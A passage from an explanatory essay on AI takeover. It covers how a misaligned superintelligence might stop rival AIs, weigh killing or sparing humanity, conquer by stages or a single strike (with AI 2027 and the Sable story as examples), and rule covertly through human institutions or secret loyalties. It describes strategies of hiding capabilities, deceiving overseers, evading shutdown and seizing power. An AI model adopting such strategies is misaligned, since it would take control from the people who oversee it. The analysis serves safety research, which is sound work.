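Conspirators also have to worry that their allies will turn on them. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people in which sixty seize power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Anyone who might later be excluded has a reason to defend the existing rules from the start. An AI that was a single agent would not have this problem, although an AI running as millions of copies might.

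Finally, conquering the world with atomic bombs would have meant killing an enormous number of people. A power with a large enough lead might instead be able to disarm all other countries almost instantly, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily. That would make a takeover more tempting for human leaders too.

Bostrom's argument shows only that an AI could lack these restraints. Training might produce an AI that dislikes risk or refuses to break certain rules. Even an AI with no scruples might prefer to get rich by working and trading within the law, because wars are wasteful and can be lost. And humans weak enough for an AI to defeat easily would not be much of a threat to it.

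Humans could still become a threat to the AI by building another one with different goals. Governments could also tax away the first AI's earnings, or its makers could replace it. An AI that expects to be replaced in six months has little reason to follow a plan to get rich in ten years.

An AI has the least reason to trade when it already has a decisive advantage. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the world's resources. If it cares only about its average share, attempting a takeover is worth 81% of those resources to it, so it would trade only if people let it have more than that. With a 20% chance of winning, the attempt is worth 18%, and a peaceful bargain is much easier to imagine. An AI that was nearly satisfied with 1% would accept a bargain in either case, unless it thought that people might break it. Whether an AI would trade therefore depends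 heavily on how quickly additional resources lose value to it, which nobody can yet predict for a superintelligence.

### How often would people end up in control?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) estimates how likely people are to use AI to take over the world, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It puts the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage at about 70%, and the chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future at about 23%. "In control" means that they can choose the long-run direction of civilization and nobody can remove them.

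In most of that 23%, a head of government is among those who take power. The most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of every democracy in AI, or an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which company leaders take power alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because their own government could stop them.

Torges arrived at the 23% by giving each route a range, such as 2–10% for the autocracy, and adding up the midpoints. The ranges combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The 70% is also a judgment, about which Torges is fairly uncertain, and nearly every route's estimate depends on it. Changing it to 35% and keeping Torges's other estimates would lower the total to roughly 12%. The numbers show what one researcher considers most dangerous, but they are not independent evidence that a decisive advantage is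 likely.

The 23% figure excludes takeover by a misaligned AI because it assumes people have solved alignment. The 70% figure is more relevant, since the same capabilities could serve either the AI or the people controlling it. Governments might also be less of an obstacle to a misaligned AI than to a company. If the most advanced AI belonged to a government project, it would already be inside the institution that was supposed to stop it.

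### Would control last?

A decisive advantage does not guarantee control later, especially if the leader's progress slows while others keep improving. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, by Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), considers how a leader might make its position permanent by keeping everyone else on Earth.

The leader could try to do this without violence by occupying the best orbits and the best sites on the Moon. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to a rival's cost of building a comparable presence in space. If that presence would otherwise cost $1 trillion, the increase is only 5–7%, which would hardly deter a rival with the future of the solar system at stake.

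Force would work better. The leader could put interceptors in orbit and destroy other countries' rockets as they took off. Stone and colleagues estimate that a system able to attempt this would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years. The United States could afford it and is already working on a similar system for missile defense. But these estimates are for today's fixed launch sites, and the blockade would be much harder to maintain against a rival that could launch from many more places or shoot down the interceptors.

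A head start alone would therefore not keep rivals out of space for long. To make its control last, a leader would probably have to use force, or sabotage its rivals before they became strong enough to resist.

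## Why a superintelligence would stop rival AIs from being built

Once a superintelligence can defeat any army, the most dangerous thing people can still do to it is build another superintelligence. An AI trying to keep control therefore has a reason to stop all other advanced AI projects, because rivals are easiest to stop before they are built.

### Why prevention pays

People who have built one superintelligence can probably build another. The engineers, chips and data centers might survive a takeover, and the second-place project might need only six more months to finish its own. Some people would also have a new reason to build one, since a friendlier superintelligence could be their only hope of overthrowing the one in charge.

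The new AI would probably have different goals from the first. Developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals, so even two companies with the same intentions could produce AIs with conflicting ones. MIRI considers this one of the main reasons a superintelligence would see people as competitors. If one AI's goal is to turn the solar system into paperclips and another's is to turn it into computers, neither can use the material the other takes.

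A rival that starts six months behind may never catch up, and by then the leader may own the power stations and factories that the rival would need. Even a rival that became just as clever would start with one data center, while the leader would have the resources of a whole planet. The rival would probably lose a war, though it might do a lot of harm first.

A leading AI would have reason to prevent even a weak rival if doing so took few resources. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will eventually build a rival, and that the rival would deprive the leader of half of everything it wants. The expected loss is 5%, so the leader should be willing to use up to 5% of its resources to remove the risk. If the chance were only one in a million, the limit would be a two-millionth of its resources. For an AI that expects to own the solar system, that would still be enough to build an enormous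 number of guards.

The leading AI also has to choose when to act. Suppose an attack today has a 60% chance of success, and waiting a month would raise this to 95%. If there is a 10% chance that a rival appears during that month and ruins the plan, waiting gives an 86% chance of success and is better. If the chance of a rival is 50%, waiting gives only 48%, and the AI should attack today. Close competition could therefore lead an AI to act before it is ready.

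### Does stopping rivals mean killing everyone?

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them for two independent reasons. One is that it could use their resources, for example by burning plants and animals for energy or by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze Earth. The other is that people might build a second superintelligence. Soares thinks killing people is easier than making everything the AI builds strong enough to withstand that rival, and much easier than surveillance, which would have to work even while clever people tried to evade it.

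Yudkowsky and Soares took a similar position in 2025. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online supplement to their book, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. But in the outcome they consider most likely, people die because the AI consumes Earth's resources, not because it fears a rival. MIRI expects a superintelligence to eliminate its rivals if it can do so easily, but thinks that even an AI too powerful to fear people could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months through the waste and heat from its factories.

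A superintelligence could stop people from ever building a rival without killing everyone. For example, it could leave people alive and well but cut off their access to advanced chips. Fear of rivals would lead to extinction only if killing everyone were the AI's best way to prevent rivals and it had no other reason to keep people alive.

### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano replied to Soares that a takeover might well kill billions of people, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He guessed an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. For the AI, the main drawback of sparing people is delay. An AI that built factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and Christiano thought keeping Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year. He also thought even a moderately advanced civilization could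 protect itself from people almost perfectly using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

Sparing people would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even a very slight concern for them could save them. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that humanity would spend far more than that on causes it barely cares about, such as treating fictional characters well. An AI might care a little about the civilization that created it, but a slight dislike of people could equally lead it not to spare them.

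A tiny share of an enormous amount can still be a lot. If an AI could reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy, and a trillionth would be a hundred million stars. An AI that valued every additional star as much as the last would spare people only if it valued them more than all the stars it gave up to do so. If each additional star mattered less to it than the last, losing that share would matter very little to it.

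Soares answered that his essay was about an AI that doesn't care at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans, but expected such an AI to build its own version of them. People who decided to preserve the wilderness might likewise change it a great deal, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. *Resources for Chapter 5*, also from the book's supplement, is firmer, saying that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. Since nobody can yet predict the goals that training would give a superintelligence, it is hard to be confident that it would care about people less than a billionth as much as it cares about everything else.

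Another commenter in the thread said that an AI could surveil people by assigning several superintelligent police to each person, which would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. The police could also run people's homes and infrastructure.

Guarding every human is plausible in the long run. If each of eight billion people had ten guards, and each guard used a kilowatt of power, the guards would need 80 terawatts. That is about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output, but roughly four times as much power as humanity uses today. A superintelligence with only Earth's power stations could not guard everyone this closely, so Soares's claim that killing is easier is most convincing just after a takeover.

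Christiano similarly thought that a weak AI might kill people because it had no other way to be sure they were harmless, but that a very powerful one would have little need to. He thought the most likely cause of extinction was a war between powerful AIs, where a few days' delay could decide who won. If he is right, an AI that had already stopped all its rivals would have less reason to exterminate people than one still at war with its rivals.

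Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people if it took over. He later lowered this to about 20% and called his original numbers extremely rough. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also predicts that a large fraction of people would die in a takeover, but describes literal extinction as unlikely.

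### Ways to stop a rival

An AI could prevent rivals in several ways, which differ greatly in what they leave of humanity:

| Method | Cost to the AI | What is left of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Low each time, but it never ends | Almost everything except advanced AI |
| Control of chips | Guarding factories and data centers | Ordinary life with limited computing |
| Political ban | Persuading governments, which then enforce it | Existing institutions, with less freedom to act |
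| Surveillance | High at first, tiny later | Life without privacy |
| A deal with people | Whatever it gives them in return | Whatever the terms allow, if the AI keeps them |
| Extermination | A risky attack and the loss of human labor | Nothing |

*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, gives examples of how an AI could forcibly stop its competitors. It could hack into their computers and destroy their data, or send tiny robots to destroy their hardware without directly harming anyone. It could also run media campaigns to get them shut down legally, or demonstrate a weapon and threaten to use it. But people can rebuild a data center, so an AI that relied on sabotage would have to keep watching for new projects.

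Watching chips is easier than watching people because the factories that make the most advanced chips are large and few. MIRI wants governments to track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. If governments could enforce this, a superintelligence probably could too. But MIRI wants these restrictions to last until scientists know how to build superintelligence safely, while an AI protecting its own rule would need them to last forever. If methods improved until a superintelligence could run on an ordinary computer, controlling chip factories would no longer be enough.

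A misaligned superintelligence might support the same ban as AI safety campaigners, as long as the ban exempted it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that anyone who can permanently halt their rivals' technological development while continuing their own will eventually dominate the world. Its example is a treaty that creates one international AI project and harshly punishes countries that defect. The leaders of that project would gain a decisive advantage without fighting. If an AI secretly controlled the project, it would gain the advantage instead.

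An AI might be able to bargain with an existing rival, but a deal in which humanity agreed not to build one would be difficult to enforce. No government can guarantee that every laboratory in the world will comply, and later governments might break the agreement. People would also have no way to hold a superintelligence to the deal once they had given up the ability to build another.

Exterminating humanity is the only method that would not need continued enforcement. But an AI that killed everyone before its robots could run the power stations would soon lose its electricity. A commenter on Soares's essay thought the first AI to attempt extermination might be too weak to succeed, and the survivors would then know about the threat.

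An AI that still needed people would therefore probably start with sabotage, persuasion or control of chips. Once it had enough robots to replace human labor, killing everyone would be much easier. But surveillance would also be easy by then, so the choice between them might depend on the slight preferences that Christiano described.

### The pivotal act

Some people in AI safety want a well-intentioned company to stop its rivals for much the same reason. Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for this kind of intervention. In the standard example, the first group to build an aligned superintelligence uses it to shut down every other project before any of them builds a misaligned one.

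*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes a broader 2015 definition of a pivotal act as anything that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". An AI could perform one by copying human researchers into computers and running them fast enough to do centuries of safety research. The essay objects to using the term for anything that delays superintelligence by a few years. One reader commented below the essay that a delay could count if people also had a plan for turning it into lasting safety.

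Critch had heard dozens of people argue that the first group to build a safe AI should shut down all other AI projects by using its AI to destroy their hardware. They reasoned that a misaligned AI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects were allowed to continue, one of them would eventually build an unsafe AI. A misaligned superintelligence that wanted paperclips could use the same argument, except that it would worry about losing its paperclips instead of about human extinction. But an aligned AI would also care about what happened to people during the shutdown, which would rule out some of the methods.

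Critch accepted the danger but did not think an AI company should plan to attack its competitors. He thought a company developing powerful AI could instead demonstrate it to influential outsiders and help them regulate the technology. He wanted humanity to be able to disable AI hardware in an emergency, but did not want AI companies to plan this. If a company planned an attack, its competitors would race harder and take more risks. The company's own staff might come to distrust each other, and the AI carrying out the attack might be misaligned.

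His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, argues that many institutions achieving the same result together would be safer. One reader of the original essay objected that people consider acting alone because they have no way to persuade the United Nations to act. But acting alone is difficult too. The follow-up quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody has found a task that an AI weak enough to be safe could do, that people couldn't already do without it, and that would stop other AIs from destroying the world a year later.

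Most of Critch's objections apply only to human organizations. A misaligned AI has no staff to recruit, and if it keeps its plan secret, its competitors won't race harder because of it. Fear of attack matters more. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that if one AI or country seems about to take over the world, everyone else has a reason to destroy it first. This is true even if the takeover is impossible, as long as people believe it could happen. An AI that planned to stop its rivals would therefore have good reason to hide the plan until it was safe from a preemptive attack.

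### Goals that give no reason to stop rivals

The argument for stopping rivals is strongest for an AI with long-term goals. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that people will build a rival that ruins the AI's plans. Over a century, the risk adds up to 63%, so an AI with a goal that lasts that long might accept a takeover with a 10% chance of failure. Over a single week, the risk is about 0.02%, so for an AI that cared only about that week, the takeover would be about 500 times riskier than leaving people alone.

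*Will artificial superintelligence kill us* warns that even a short, simple task might not be safe. Its example is an AI that has to keep a cup on a table for a week. The AI might rearrange the atoms of the solar system to reduce the chance of failure from one in a billion to one in a trillion. But this makes sense only if it can do so with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of knocking over the cup, and starting a war with humanity would usually be riskier than that.

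Even a goal that needs few resources can give an AI a reason to stop rivals if the goal lasts long enough. If an AI wanted only to preserve one library for a million years, a rival might appear at any time in that period and want the land. Other goals give no reason to stop rivals, however long they last. An AI that wanted someone to prove a theorem, and didn't care who, would welcome a rival that might prove it sooner. An AI that refused to use force or deception might want to stop rivals but would have fewer ways to do it.

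A superintelligence with a decisive advantage would not be a small player in a large economy, so the Foresight Institute's argument about small players would not apply to it. The Institute argues that such a player has an interest in upholding the rules that let it benefit from everyone else's work, which may be true of most AIs. It also suggests that advanced AIs might remain specialized services that do particular jobs with limited time and resources.

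MIRI expects companies to keep building AIs that pursue long-term objectives, because customers want them. It argues that the same persistence that makes these AIs useful would also lead them to treat people as obstacles. But even a year-long project ends, so training an AI to finish one might not give it goals that continue afterward, though developers can't yet be sure of that.

A superintelligence with harmless goals would not be enough to make the world safe if it let people build others, because one of those might be more ambitious. If each new superintelligence had an independent 80% chance of being willing to leave its rivals alone, there would be only an 11% chance that the first ten were all willing. But an ambitious latecomer would have to overcome the existing superintelligences, which would probably be much harder than overcoming people.

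## One decisive strike or conquest by stages

A misaligned superintelligence would begin in a data center that people own and can switch off. To become a singleton, it would have to take control of the world from there. It might stay hidden until it could defeat everyone at once, or it might gain power gradually, through steps that people could have resisted one by one.

### Everywhere at once

In 2022, Yudkowsky described a takeover without battles. The AI gets people who don't know they are working for an AI to help it make microscopic machines. The machines copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed and all attack at the same moment. He thought losing to a sufficiently capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

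Yudkowsky offered this as a lower bound, since a superintelligence would use a better plan if it found one. If the machines can also build whatever the AI needs, it no longer depends on people and can kill everyone without losing its electricity.

*Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of KatjaGrace's reading guide, divides Bostrom's version into four phases. The first two lead to an intelligence explosion. In the third, the AI prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping human control. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing everyone at the start so that nobody can oppose the rest of the plan.

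Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He calls one of these a superpower only if the AI is much better at it than the rest of civilization combined. An AI with all six superpowers would have little need to conquer countries one at a time.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compared a superintelligence among humans to a human among mice. Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant among mice. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse, but it doesn't rule over mice. If Davis is right, even a very intelligent AI might have to build power slowly.

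### Starting from human level

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could overthrow humanity without being superintelligent. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and might soon number in the billions.

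In the scenario Karnofsky imagines, the AIs could not win on the first day, because people could shut down the servers. They mostly behave well while companies spread them through the economy. A few cause trouble, but not enough to make the world stop using AI. Others acquire a headquarters, property where they can run without fear of being switched off. They might get it through human allies, recruited with threats or with promises of good treatment after the takeover. The headquarters grows until governments hesitate to attack it, and the AIs go on the offensive once they are strong enough to win.

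People could resist at each of these points. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but compares the AIs to rebels in a civil war, who avoid hopeless attacks and then quickly start fighting when they see a chance to win together. His argument assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it. If half of them didn't, people would have hundreds of millions of AIs on their side.

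The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also begins with an AI that is too weak to win immediately. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable, a new AI model, spends a night working on mathematics problems with 200,000 chips. Passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say that it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention.

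Sable's developer releases it to corporate customers a few days later. Copies on the customers' networks begin to coordinate, steal the model and run it secretly on 2,000 chips. Sable doesn't yet know how to make itself smarter without changing its own goals. It spends about five months gathering money, human helpers and robots, then starts sabotaging rival AI projects.

Sable then uses the cancer-causing virus to weaken humanity while choosing whom to save, since it still needs people to run the power stations and data centers. Within six months a tenth of humanity is dead, and every available chip is running a version of Sable to find cures. Robots replace the dead workers. Sable does not become a superintelligence until three years after leaving the laboratory, when it understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself.

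Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a real takeover would need all these stages. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario among the plausible ones. Sable's developer could have told it to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped almost straight from the mathematics problems to superintelligence.

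Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sees each obstacle that the fictional AI Sable faces as an opportunity to stop a real one. For example, companies could better protect their models from theft, or pay more attention when an AI starts thinking in a language that nobody understands. Kraus also finds it implausible that the world would react so little. In the story, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years.

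### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose a conquest takes twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, and a single failure ends it. The chance that every step succeeds is:

0.95^20 = 0.36

The AI would do better to attempt one strike with a 40% chance of success than to attempt conquest by stages. For the staged conquest to have a 90% chance of success, each step would need a 99.5% chance.

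But a worldwide strike has many parts too. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If the AI had to disarm all nine at once, with an independent 95% chance of success in each, it would have a 63% chance of disarming them all. It would also have to prepare in secret, which might take many steps. The main advantage of a strike is that its victims don't know they need to resist until it is too late.

The 36% figure also depends on the steps being independent and every failure being fatal. Other assumptions give very different results:

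| Assumption about the twenty steps | Chance that the conquest succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each has a 5% risk of failure, and any failure is fatal | 36% |
| The risk starts at 5% and halves after each success | 90% |
| The risk is always 5%, but the AI survives four failures in five and can try again | 81% |
| The risk starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point after each success | 4% |

In a staged conquest, one gain often makes the next easier. An AI can use money to buy computers, then use the computers for research that earns more money. It can also survive many failures, because a failed theft by an AI may look like ordinary crime. But if people notice the AI's gains and start to resist, every success makes the next step harder. A staged conquest therefore works best if people don't recognize the early steps as part of a conquest, or if they profit from them.

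The outcomes of the steps may also share a cause. If they all depend on whether people trust the AI, and people who trust it will agree to everything, then a 95% chance of trust gives a 95% chance of complete success.

*Resources for Part II*, from the book's online supplement, applies similar arithmetic to Sable's story. Each choice that Yudkowsky and Soares made might be plausible, but the story as a whole is very unlikely. If they made twenty choices, each with a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a million. They reply that many other paths lead to the same ending, just as someone can predict that a strong chess program will win without predicting its moves.

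This reply works if the AI has several ways past each obstacle. If it has three independent ways, each with a 60% chance of working, and failed attempts don't give it away, it gets past the obstacle 94% of the time. But the extra ways don't help if one precaution, such as better computer security, blocks all three. *Why did you pick this setup?*, also from the supplement, invites skeptics to write their own detailed stories, and says that optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically powerless or easy to align.

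### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and the one in which the race continues combines staged conquest with a sudden strike. OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and the government sets up a committee with the company to oversee the project. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in this ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

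OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. In November, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, and secretly gives it the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, and makes sure that the committee sees only reassuring evidence. China, now three months behind and frightened of misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

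By December, powerful officials are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day. It could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still manage to unplug it. Colonizing space a few years later would lose it only a tiny part of what it could eventually reach, while a failed coup might stop it permanently. So it decides to work through the existing political system. *AI 2027* describes December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

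In 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose their jobs, but with Agent-5's help the government manages the change so well that they are happy to be replaced. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US in Beijing. The American and Chinese AIs have different goals, but they have already agreed to support each other against humans. Both countries create special economic zones, where AIs plan the factories and most regulations don't apply. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

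The arms race ends in 2029 with a treaty proposed by the AIs. Both countries replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a jointly designed system that is supposedly meant to help everyone flourish but is really a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. Its factories spread around the world, and most people live on a luxurious basic income. They know they would lose a war against the AIs, but every week without one makes them more confident that it won't happen.

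By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and builds around them for about three months. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an obstacle. A biological attack kills most of humanity within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors. By 2035, robots work throughout the solar system, and data centers and laboratories have replaced human civilization on Earth.

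These dates are tentative. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI when the scenario came out, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

By late 2029, Consensus-1 already has the robots, the factories and the weapons, and no rival, so it is probably a singleton before it attacks. It kills people because they are in its way, two and a half years after they probably lost their last chance to stop it. Most of its earlier gains needed someone's consent. The committee had to keep Agent-4 running, the President had to reject a pause, and the generals had to let AI control weapons.

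Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that a misaligned AI would want its own industry first so that it could kill everyone "without the lights going out". He compares this buildup to Willow Run, Ford's Second World War bomber factory, which was producing a bomber every hour three years after the government asked for it. The scenario assumes that a superintelligence could transform industry in about one year, but Alexander says he is skeptical. If the transformation took ten years, several new governments would have a chance to change course, and other AI projects would have time to catch up.

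### Could people survive the strike?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers an objection from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI could turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters. With these defenses, the final biological attack would still be extremely dangerous, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone.

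Kokotajlo agreed that a messier war was plausible, and said the authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. But he doubted that anyone could build the defenses. He thought OpenBrain and DeepCent would by then have bought up, merged with or crushed their competitors, so the only AIs capable of the work would be misaligned. He added that even if France protected its power grid from hackers, it would still have to defeat a robot army built by the world's two largest economies.

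Both replies assume the AI has already gone through the earlier stages. Buterin's objection is much stronger against an AI that skips them, because such an AI would have no robot army to finish a war its first strike failed to win.

In the same discussion, the researcher Tom Davidson argued that an aligned AI six months behind might still be in time, since building factories and robots takes years. Kokotajlo thought a six-month gap was probably too large. Davidson also suggested asking the AI for the fifty most promising defensive technologies and having human experts make their own list. If the AI left out a great idea that the experts had found, that would be evidence it was holding back.

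Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such evidence meant. He compared the AI to OpenAI, which he thought could do much more to prevent a concentration of power, though the public doesn't conclude from this that the company is evil. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, replied that pressure from everyone at OpenBrain would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining a few worried employees and leaders who trusted the AI. Davidson's test is therefore most useful if the leaders are suspicious before they come to depend on the AI.

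### What each route leaves behind

An agent that has defeated its opponents still has to govern. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in three weeks, then spent most of the next eight years fighting insurgents. An AI that struck suddenly could have a similar problem. If it killed 99% of people, 80 million would be left, and it would have to find or rule them. Even if it killed everyone, it would need some way to stop its own copies from fighting each other.

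After a decisive strike, the AI could take its time over the rest of its conquest. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom thought that even an agent with human-level intelligence could take over much of the reachable universe if it was patient, careful about risks to its survival, internally coordinated and free of opponents. A successful strike could remove the AI's opponents but wouldn't make it internally coordinated.

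A strike against a government's leaders could leave its institutions intact. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The new ruler then inherits the tax offices, courts and police. But a coup captures only one country, so an AI that wanted to rule the world would have to take over the others in stages.

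An AI that conquers in stages builds its government as it goes. When Consensus-1 attacks, it already runs the factories and the armed forces, and politicians have been following AI advice for years. But an AI that conquers in stages may also owe something to those who helped it. Rome conquered Italy over about two centuries by turning defeated cities into allies, and in 91 BC many of those allies rebelled. Karnofsky's AIs would have human helpers who expected a reward, and Consensus-1 has to serve the goals of two earlier AIs. An AI that had to share power to win would not be a singleton if its partners could still break away.

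Staged conquest also makes the final attack optional. If the land people lived on had mattered less to Consensus-1's goals, it could have stopped after the treaty and let them keep holding elections that no longer had any effect.

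## Hidden rule behind human institutions

An AI that left elections, courts and companies in place might never have to reveal that it ruled. Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, while remaining "virtually undetectable" in everyday life.

A covert singleton hides its rule while human institutions keep their formal authority. Parliaments still pass laws, judges interpret them, and shareholders elect boards. Daily life could look the same as in a free country.

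### A test of authority

The test of who really rules is whether an institution's order would take effect if the AI opposed it. If so, the institution has final authority; otherwise, the AI does.

To test whether an AI covertly rules, the order has to concern something that matters to the AI. A covert ruler might let a parliament double the income tax. An order to shut the AI down or build its replacement would be a much better test, because a singleton must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy.

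*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* sets a stricter standard for "meaningful human control". People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The paper argues that nobody could keep this much control over a superintelligence. An institution could have final authority with only the powers to override the AI and shut it down, but it might not know when to use them if it didn't understand the AI.

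Japan's emperors failed the test for centuries, even though they formally appointed the shoguns, the military rulers who governed in their name. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called on warriors to overthrow the shogunate's regent. The regent's army took Kyoto about a month later and sent Go-Toba into exile. In 1627 the shogunate canceled honors that Emperor Go-Mizunoo had granted to Buddhist monks, and the emperor abdicated two years later.

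But the shoguns ruled openly, so anyone who wanted to resist knew whom to fight. They also needed lords and soldiers, who could change sides. In the 1860s several powerful domains turned against the shogunate and overthrew it in the emperor's name. Even today's dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, as Forethought points out, but an AI with its own robots might not.

### Advice that nobody rejects

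A president could make every decision himself but base all of them on an AI's briefings. A commenter on Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) thought this was starting to look like "decision handoff in disguise".

The president still has final authority if people would obey him against the AI's advice. If he ordered the AI's data centers shut down, soldiers could cut the power. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is still this vulnerable at the end of 2027.

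Hidden rule is precarious. If each new president has a 5% chance of rejecting the AI's advice and shutting it down, the chance that at least one of the next ten does so is about 40%. To lower that to 1%, the AI would have to keep the risk to about 0.1% per president.

A superintelligence might rule through human institutions by helping the candidates it favors win and influencing what everyone else reads. It could then prevent threats to its rule by persuasion alone, even though soldiers would still obey any order the president gave, including one to act against it. Whether the AI rules therefore also depends on how likely the president is to give that order. An institution that could overrule the AI, but never will because the AI controls what its members believe, has only formal authority.

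Officials might also be unable to act without the AI. If it runs the army's communications and nobody remembers how to work without it, the order to shut it down may never reach the soldiers.

After occupying Egypt in 1882, Britain ruled it partly through advice. The khedive, Egypt's hereditary ruler, kept his throne and his ministers. In 1884 the British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, made clear that ministers who rejected British advice on important questions would have to leave office. In 1893 Khedive Abbas II chose a new prime minister without British approval and had to drop him within days.

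British troops were stationed in Egypt, so everyone knew that Britain's advice was really an order. But a president might follow an AI's advice for decades without discovering whether he could refuse it. The AI would have no reason to let him find out as long as he kept agreeing.

### Secret loyalties

An AI has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its owners but actually works for someone else. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, compares such an AI to a human spy. It might pretend to put the law and the good of society first while secretly helping a small group. It differs from a spy in scale, because a few compromised systems could give rise to an entire AI workforce.

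Forethought worries most about the leaders of AI projects, especially if they have replaced their employees with AIs loyal only to them. A misaligned AI could make the systems that armies and ministries use loyal to itself if it helped to build them.

*AI Integrity (2026)*, a paper on defending against such tampering, distinguishes secret loyalties from the simpler problems of ideological bias, such as consistently favoring one government's views, and basic backdoors, which make a model behave badly when a particular trigger phrase appears. The paper also discusses sabotage that makes a model less capable, which ordinary performance tests can detect fairly easily. A secretly loyal AI might do very well on those tests, since good work would persuade people to trust it with more responsibility.

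Suppose a defense minister orders a fleet of drones to bomb the AI's main data center. The drones have obeyed every order for six years, but this time they report a fault and fly home. The minister controlled the drones on every mission except an attack on the AI. If other forces could still destroy the data center, the AI would need to control enough weapons to stop them too.

Earlier exercises might have given no warning. Suppose officials initially think there is a 10% chance that the drones secretly obey an AI. If disloyal drones would refuse one ordinary order in a hundred, seeing them obey a hundred in a row should lower that estimate to about 4%. But if they would refuse only an order to attack the AI, their obedience to ordinary orders is no evidence of loyalty. A mock attack would be a better test, unless the drones could tell it wasn't real.

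Buying weapons from several companies would help only if their systems were independent. If each of five suppliers has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all five are compromised is one in 100,000. If all five use the same AI to write their software, that chance could be close to 10%.

### An AI that only stops rivals

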